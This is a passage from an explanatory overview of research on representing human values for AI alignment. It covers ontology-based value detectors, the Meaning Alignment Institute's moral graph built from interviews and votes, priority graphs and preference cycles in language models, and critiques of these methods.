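A program that could reliably find values in text with an ontology could do much of the labelling and linking. De Giorgis and Gangemi tested this approach on annotated Reddit comments. A tool turned each comment into a small graph, and a detector looked up every node among the triggers. The tool produced graphs for 944 of 1,000 annotations (306 different sentences, since several people had annotated each one). The detector found at least one folk value in 855 of these, or 91 per cent.

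This figure measures coverage, not accuracy, because nobody had labelled the comments with folk values. The human annotations of moral foundations provide a rough check. The detector found folk values in 220 of the 228 cases where the annotator had chosen a moral foundation (96 per cent), and in 635 of the 716 where the annotator had chosen none (89 per cent). Folk values are broader than moral foundations, so the detector should differ somewhat from the annotators. But a detector that finds values in nearly every comment isn't much help in deciding which ones to label. In one case it found the value "learning" in a sentence about changing "the course of a national election", because it matched "course" in the sense of a class.

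In *Explainable Moral Values*, Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy, though on artificial text. They gave a language model example sentences for one of ten values, had it write more, and labelled the new sentences with that value. This produced 6,844 usable sentences. A program called a reasoner then estimated how well each sentence fitted the ontology's description of each value. The table shows the best accuracy for each kind of information. Guessing would score about 0.10.

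| Information given to the classifier | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The reasoner's estimates | 0.50 |
| The words in the sentence | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.62 |

The ontology evidently adds information that the words alone don't supply. However, no person checked the labels, and the words that helped included first names such as John and Sarah, which come from the way the model writes stories and have nothing to do with values. Only 30 per cent of the sentences fitted the description of their intended value better than any other. In one classifier, the strongest sign of subversion was a good fit with the description of care. Lazzari and colleagues suggest that the ontology needs finer distinctions. Their method also can't classify a sentence as non-moral, so it couldn't be used to filter comments.

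On this evidence, neither detector is good enough to label a value dataset without human review. Either could suggest labels or links for a person to accept or reject.

### What became of the 2023 proposal

There is little sign that anyone has built the graph Liscio and colleagues proposed. De Giorgis and Gangemi and the VAST team don't cite the proposal, but both papers appeared in the same year as it did, so this isn't strong evidence of neglect. An overview of the wider research programme by Liscio and colleagues lists work on identifying values, classifying them in text, estimating individuals' priorities and combining them, but no knowledge graph. The moral graph in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* has a different purpose, as it links values according to which one people consider wiser in a context.

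Nobody seems to have combined existing work to tell a developer which labels from two value datasets can be used together, although most of the necessary parts exist. The ValueNet ontology provides a vocabulary, Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies provide checkable definitions, VAST provides relations with dates and places, and the cross-domain studies provide measures of transfer.

### Too many pairs to check

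The amount of manual work may be one reason. Suppose a developer has ten datasets with 12 values each. There are 45 pairs of datasets, and each has 144 pairs of values to compare, for a total of 6,480. If three people each spend a minute on every pair of values, the work takes 324 person-hours, before any labelling tests.

Linking every value to one of Schwartz's ten instead takes 120 links, or six hours at the same rate. If the values are spread evenly, about a tenth of the pairs will share a Schwartz value, leaving people roughly 650 pairs to compare. This saves a lot of time, but it imposes one theory's categories on every dataset. A free market economy has no obvious place among the ten. In the example, it is under self-direction because companies make their own choices, but someone else could reasonably choose power or achievement. People would never compare two values that mean the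 same thing if the dataset builders had put them under different headings.

A builder can reduce this problem by allowing a value to have several broader values, each with a source, or none. De Giorgis and Gangemi linked folk values to the established theories only where possible. The builder could also compare a random sample of pairs that don't share a Schwartz value to estimate how many matches the shortcut misses.

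### Links built on unreliable labels

A more serious objection is that a link can't be more reliable than the labels it connects. The kappa of 0.68 in the example is much higher than real labels would allow. When crowd workers applied the actual Covid values, they agreed on autonomy about as often as they would by chance. If people using the same definition reach a kappa of only 0.2, two labels with the same meaning would also agree at about 0.2. The developer would then keep the two labels separate only because people had applied them inconsistently.

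Workers agreed poorly on 26 of the 47 Covid and energy values. If a developer picked two values at random, the chance that both had better than poor agreement would be about (21/47)², or 20 per cent. Landscape preservation is one of the few values that could support a useful link.

The builder should store the agreement within each label next to the agreement between labels. If both are low, the builder should enter "unknown", improve the definitions and label the comments again. Inconsistent labels also make quantitative links unreliable, since a classifier trained on them will transfer badly to any dataset.

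The people who gave the opinions could correct some of these mistakes. Liscio and colleagues want them to have explicit channels for questioning what a system has inferred about their values. A villager who disagrees with the merger of autonomy and freedom could look up the comparison behind it, including its date and the comments annotators used, and point out comments where only one of the two labels applies.

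## Value graphs built from people's judgements and from model choices

Experts chose the values and links in most of the value graphs described so far. A builder can instead collect the links as data by asking people to compare values or by recording which value a model puts first.

### From an answer to a values card

*What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, describes a way to build a graph of values from interviews. Each interview starts with a question that someone might ask a chatbot. In the trial, each participant picked one of three: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to get a 10-year-old to do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

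The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its response, and an interviewing chatbot (GPT-4) asks why. Many people begin with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects, when the person last faced a similar choice, or whom they admire for choosing well. These questions are meant to reveal what the person pays attention to when choosing. The chatbot leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want a place that is open and that suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

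The chatbot puts what remains on a values card with a title and a short summary, which the participant can edit. A villager who starts with "No turbines, ever" might end up with a card called "Keeping familiar places". A chatbot following it would attend to the places residents would miss and their memories of those places. Cards are more specific than one-word labels. For honesty, the paper has three cards, one about the strength of one's evidence, one about the risk of being misunderstood and one about speaking as one's authentic self.

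Software then merges cards that direct attention to exactly the same things. In the trial, 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card, and 95 per cent felt their card still represented them well after merging.

### Asking which value is wiser

One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other value in that context. The wiser value may clarify what mattered about the other, or balance it with another concern. For example, participants agreed that igniting a child's curiosity is wiser than inspiring discipline, since both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity is the better way to reach it. When they compared igniting curiosity with fostering a healthy family environment, they saw neither as wiser than the other, since these are different aims.

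The graph's links come from votes on short stories:

1. GPT-4 groups cards that could plausibly be less wise and wiser versions of each other, and names a context, such as "when advising someone in distress".
2. It writes a story about a person who used to choose by the first card and now chooses by the second.
3. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.
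4. If most voters agree, the graph gains a link from the first card to the second, labelled with the context.

The three researchers work with the Meaning Alignment Institute, which first reported the trial in 2023. According to its report, *OpenAI x DFT*, the builders drop a link if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, the answers are too scattered, or the link would create a loop. Disagreement about direction led them to drop only two of the 71 possible links that had enough votes.

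GPT-4 had already chosen pairs in which one card could improve on the other, so the agreement is less remarkable than it looks. A pair such as cheap electricity and an untouched landscape might never reach a vote, because moving from one to the other is a change of aim. The method is therefore better at recording how people refine a value than at settling conflicts between values. The researchers hope that people on both sides of a conflict will often accept a third card as wiser than their own. In the village, this might be a card about sharing the gains with the households that lose most.

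### Choosing a value for a new case

When a user sends a message, a language model describes the context, and software searches the graph for the closest contexts. It retrieves the highest-ranked card for that context, and the model writes a response that attends to what is on the card. The next message may have a different context and therefore a different card.

The ranking uses PageRank, a method devised for web pages. In its usual form, every card gets the same small base score and passes 85 per cent of its total score along its outgoing links. Suppose the villagers compared four cards for "when a resident can't decide". They judged "help residents work out what they'd gain and lose" wiser than both "list both sides" and "trust your first instinct". They also judged "help residents hear from the neighbours who'd lose most" wiser than the card about gains and losses.

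- List both sides, and trust your first instinct: 0.15 each
- Work out gains and losses: 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.405
- Hear from neighbours: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 = 0.494

The card "working out gains and losses" has two incoming links, but "hearing from neighbours" ranks first with only one, because that link comes from a high-scoring card. PageRank can therefore favour a value that few people have considered but that improves on a popular one. However, this result depends on a single link, and nobody compared the winning card directly with the two lowest cards.

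### What the trial found

The participants were 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and half of them finished within 15 minutes. They produced 85 cards and 100 links. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process. When shown their card beside a wiser and a less wise neighbour, 89 per cent thought its position was fair.

To compare the method with written principles, the researchers ran two more studies with 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's. One group proposed rules for a chatbot, repeating an earlier exercise by Anthropic, and the other discussed the abortion question. People who had built the moral graph gave more favourable answers on every relevant survey question, including the one about whether they trusted the process.

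This is good evidence that people liked taking part. But people might be pleased by an attentive interview and a well-written summary of their views, whatever happens to the summary afterwards. The participants also hadn't used a model trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once such graphs had consequences that some people disliked.

In another test, participants were asked which cards would be wise to apply to their chosen question. They picked 38.2 per cent of the cards written for that question and 38.3 per cent of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise to new situations. However, software had first selected cards similar to the participant's own. The result also fits poorly with the claim that values depend heavily on context. If cards about homework suit a question about abortion as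 well as cards written for it, some of them may be rather general.

The researchers also checked whether cards from people with relevant experience rose in the ranking. In the 60 conversations where a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more people voted, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This is the intended result, but it comes from only one card on one topic.

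### What has been trained since

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways to turn a moral graph into training data. Human or AI judges can score responses by how well they follow the winning card. Or a developer can generate one response for each card and mark the wiser card's response as preferred, which turns every link into a preference pair.

In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to fine-tune an open model and have crowd workers evaluate it. He warned that a graph might have to be larger than expected to improve on existing methods. In 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on synthetic conversations rather than on data from a value graph. For these conversations, a language model identified what deserved attention in each situation. WiseLLama-8B marks the parts of its responses that a value inspired. Its description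 gives no test results and says that no paper accompanies the model.

No one seems to have published a test of a model trained on the links that the 500 participants made. The trial shows what these Americans endorsed in 2023, just after an interview, but not how a model trained on their links would behave. A direct test would train three copies of the same model, one on responses chosen using the whole graph, one on responses chosen using the cards without the links, and one on responses chosen using written principles. People who had no part in building the graph could then compare the models' responses to new questions.

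### Graphs of a model's priorities

A graph can also describe the choices a model already makes. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, define a priority graph for a context C as:

G_C = (V, E_C)

V is a set of values and instructions, and E_C is the set of links between them in that context. A link runs from A₁ to A₂ exactly when

M(D, A₁, C) > M(D, A₂, C)

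D is the model's decision between A₁ and A₂, which follows the probability distribution p_θ(D | A₁, A₂, C), where θ stands for the model's parameters. M measures how far the decision favours each option. Tang and colleagues deliberately leave M open, so a researcher has to choose a measure, such as the share of runs in which the model picks each option. With that measure, a model that puts cheap electricity above landscape in 51 per cent of runs gets the same link as one that does so in 99 per cent.

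Unlike an arrow in a moral graph, a priority link starts at the value the model puts first and shows only that preference, whether or not anyone would call it wise.

The context covers the user, the earlier conversation, the date and any information from outside tools. A novelist may want creativity above factual accuracy, while a researcher wants accuracy first, so the same model can have a different graph for each of them.

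### A cycle, and how splitting the context removes it

Suppose a developer asks a model for advice about the wind farm and records which value each answer puts first. Half the questions are written from the viewpoint of a tenant who struggles to pay the electricity bill, and half from that of a council drawing up a 30-year plan. The figures are invented.

| Choice | Tenant | Council | Both together |
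|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap electricity over landscape | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Landscape over local ownership | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Local ownership over cheap electricity | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the combined figures, electricity beats landscape, landscape beats ownership, and ownership beats electricity. No ranking fits these results, because whichever value the developer puts first loses to one of the others.

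Separating the two contexts removes the cycle, which appears only because the developer averaged over both. Within each context, the model follows a consistent order. It ranks electricity first, then landscape, then ownership for the tenant, and landscape first, then ownership, then electricity for the council.

### How consistent model choices are

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found something similar in real models. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. In one task, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, such inconsistencies were too large to explain as random noise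 around a single ranking. They remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

These rankings may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge or different shortcuts, rather than different value systems. It also took several rankings to explain how some models compared the populations of US cities, which have a single correct order. The statistical method doesn't show which ranking applies in which situation, so a developer can't simply use its results as contexts.

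Averaging can also hide inconsistency. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Each violation broke one of seven principles, such as fairness or physical care, so a complete set had 21 comparisons, one for each pair of principles. The researchers tested each model at six levels of severity, with each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets.

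In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's favoured option in every pair. Random choices would produce a consistent ranking in only about one set in 400. But in just 8 sets, the model favoured the higher-ranked principle with a probability of at least 90 per cent in every pair. Reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. In one of these, physical care fell from first place to second-last in Grok's ranking.

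When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a tidy ranking with physical care first and loyalty last. These average rankings matched none of the individual sets. A developer who looked only at the averages would conclude that the models share a stable moral hierarchy. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers leave open whether reasoning would make them more consistent.

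Some scoring methods cannot show cycles. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test in which a model resolves 3,000 dilemmas. Each value behind the chosen action counts as a win over the values behind the rejected one. The Elo system, which is used to rate chess players, then turns these wins into one number for each of the 16 values. Those numbers can always be put in order, so the test produces a ranking even if the model's choices contain cycles.

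It is better to report the inconsistency as well. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest links and counts those links. In the village cycle, this is one link in three. When models compared names, it was about 28 per cent of links for the two worst wordings of the question.

### Whether the conflicts can be resolved

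Tang and colleagues answer the question in their title with a partial yes. Some conflicts rest on false information, and a model could resolve these by checking a user's claims against trusted sources. For example, if a user says the village has already voted for the wind farm, the model can look up the result. Tang and colleagues regard many ethical and value conflicts as irreducible, since centuries of philosophy have produced no agreed answer. For these, a model might decline to answer, set out several perspectives or let the user choose the priorities in advance. They don't choose among these options, and they report no experiment.

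Removing a cycle doesn't resolve a conflict of this kind. A model with a consistent ranking still has to give up either the landscape or cheap electricity, and the villagers may still disagree about which. Conversely, a cycle may come only from the order of the answer options.

### The case for structured models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for giving values more structure. They want to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. A person may want meaningful connection, but a recommendation system records this as engagement, the company as daily active users and the market as quarterly revenue. Each stage loses information about what the person valued.

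The paper objects to two common ways of representing values. Preferences record what people chose but not why, so compulsive scrolling can look the same as friendship. Plain text, such as a list of principles, doesn't specify what counts as a value or how two values fit together. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could justify supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas.

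The alternative is a thick model of value, which limits what can count as a value and how values relate, much as grammar limits how sentences are formed but not what people say with them. A model might require a value to matter for its own sake, to come from an actual practice, to remain useful from several points of view, or to improve on an earlier value. The moral graph combines the first and last of these requirements.

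The Meaning Alignment Institute has since applied the argument to Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models in *Model Integrity and Character*, a post from February 2026. The institute welcomes the constitution's detailed account of honesty but objects that the document has no formal account of how values relate or how to revise them, which makes it hard to trace a mistake back to the value that caused it.

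The objection to bare preferences is convincing, because in the village with two opposed groups, preference labels showed an even split but no reasons for it. The objection to text is weaker, because a values card is also text, and a model still has to interpret "memories residents attach to the ridge". The structure makes auditing easier, since a reader can look up the card, the context and the votes behind a response. It may also make behaviour more consistent, but that needs testing. Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

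### Who may define a context

A developer can remove any cycle by splitting the context finely enough. With a separate context for every pair of values, no set of choices is inconsistent, but the graph can't predict anything. A developer could also choose contexts to get a particular answer. In the example, calling the tenant's question "advice about household bills" favours cheap electricity before anyone has voted.

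In the moral graph trial, GPT-4 wrote the contexts, and participants saw them when they voted. A stricter procedure would let the people affected propose contexts, finalize the list before collecting any choices, and keep a context split into narrower ones only if they predict new choices better than the original context does.

### Whether "wiser" hides a majority vote

Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish their method from voting on values, because a popular card can lose to one that its own supporters consider wiser. But a majority still decides each link. Suppose 90 villagers live far from the turbines and 10 live beside them. If 85 of the first group call one card wiser than another and all 10 of the second group say the reverse, the link could well enter the graph, depending on what counts as a substantial minority.

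The institute reports many cases in which Republicans and Democrats backed different values but agreed on a third as wiser. But it did not require groups to agree, and considered only how much voters disagreed overall. A builder could store the votes by group and accept a link only if most people in each affected group support it. This would protect the 10 households, though someone would have to decide which groups count.

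### How the interviewer shapes the answers

A published transcript shows how much an interviewer, in this case a chatbot, can matter. One participant said that abortion was murder, and after several questions the chatbot showed them a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging other religions would violate their own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the institute wanted one model for people of every background. The participant's last answer was still "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting the value.

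Even a neutral conversation with a chatbot may change what people report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults give advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each told not to recommend anything. A control group read fixed AI-written text instead. Immediately afterwards, those who talked with a model put more weight on personal goals, especially achievement and power, than the control group. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire, or about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and had almost vanished by the next task. A values card written at the end of an interview could record a similar temporary shift, though Rahman and colleagues did not test interviews about values.

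The stories are a more obvious source of influence, because GPT-4 is instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. To test for this, a builder could show half the voters a story in the opposite direction. If 70 per cent accept the move from discipline to curiosity and 65 per cent accept the reverse, the votes mostly measure how persuasive the stories are. To test the interviews, a builder could randomly assign participants to different models and ask them a week later whether they still endorse their cards.

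### How many links a large graph needs

The 85 cards in the trial have 85 × 84/2 = 3,570 possible pairs. A graph with ten contexts would have 35,700 possible comparisons. Collecting 20 votes on each comparison would require 238,000 people if each person voted three times.

A builder can skip most pairs, as the trial did. If people's judgements were perfectly consistent, a good sorting method could rank 85 values with fewer than 500 comparisons. But this method assumes there are no cycles, and a builder should check for them.

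Even the trial's 100 links were based on little data. With three stories each, 500 people could cast 1,500 votes, or 15 per link on average. If 70 per cent of people would support a link, the standard error with 15 votes is about 12 percentage points, so some links probably have the wrong status. Edelman and colleagues list scaling to larger and more diverse populations as an open question.

Language models can fill such a graph cheaply, and the Meaning Alignment Institute has listed a large synthetic moral graph among its projects. People should vote on a random sample of the synthetic links, because the graph is meant to record what people consider wise and could otherwise record mainly a language model's choices.
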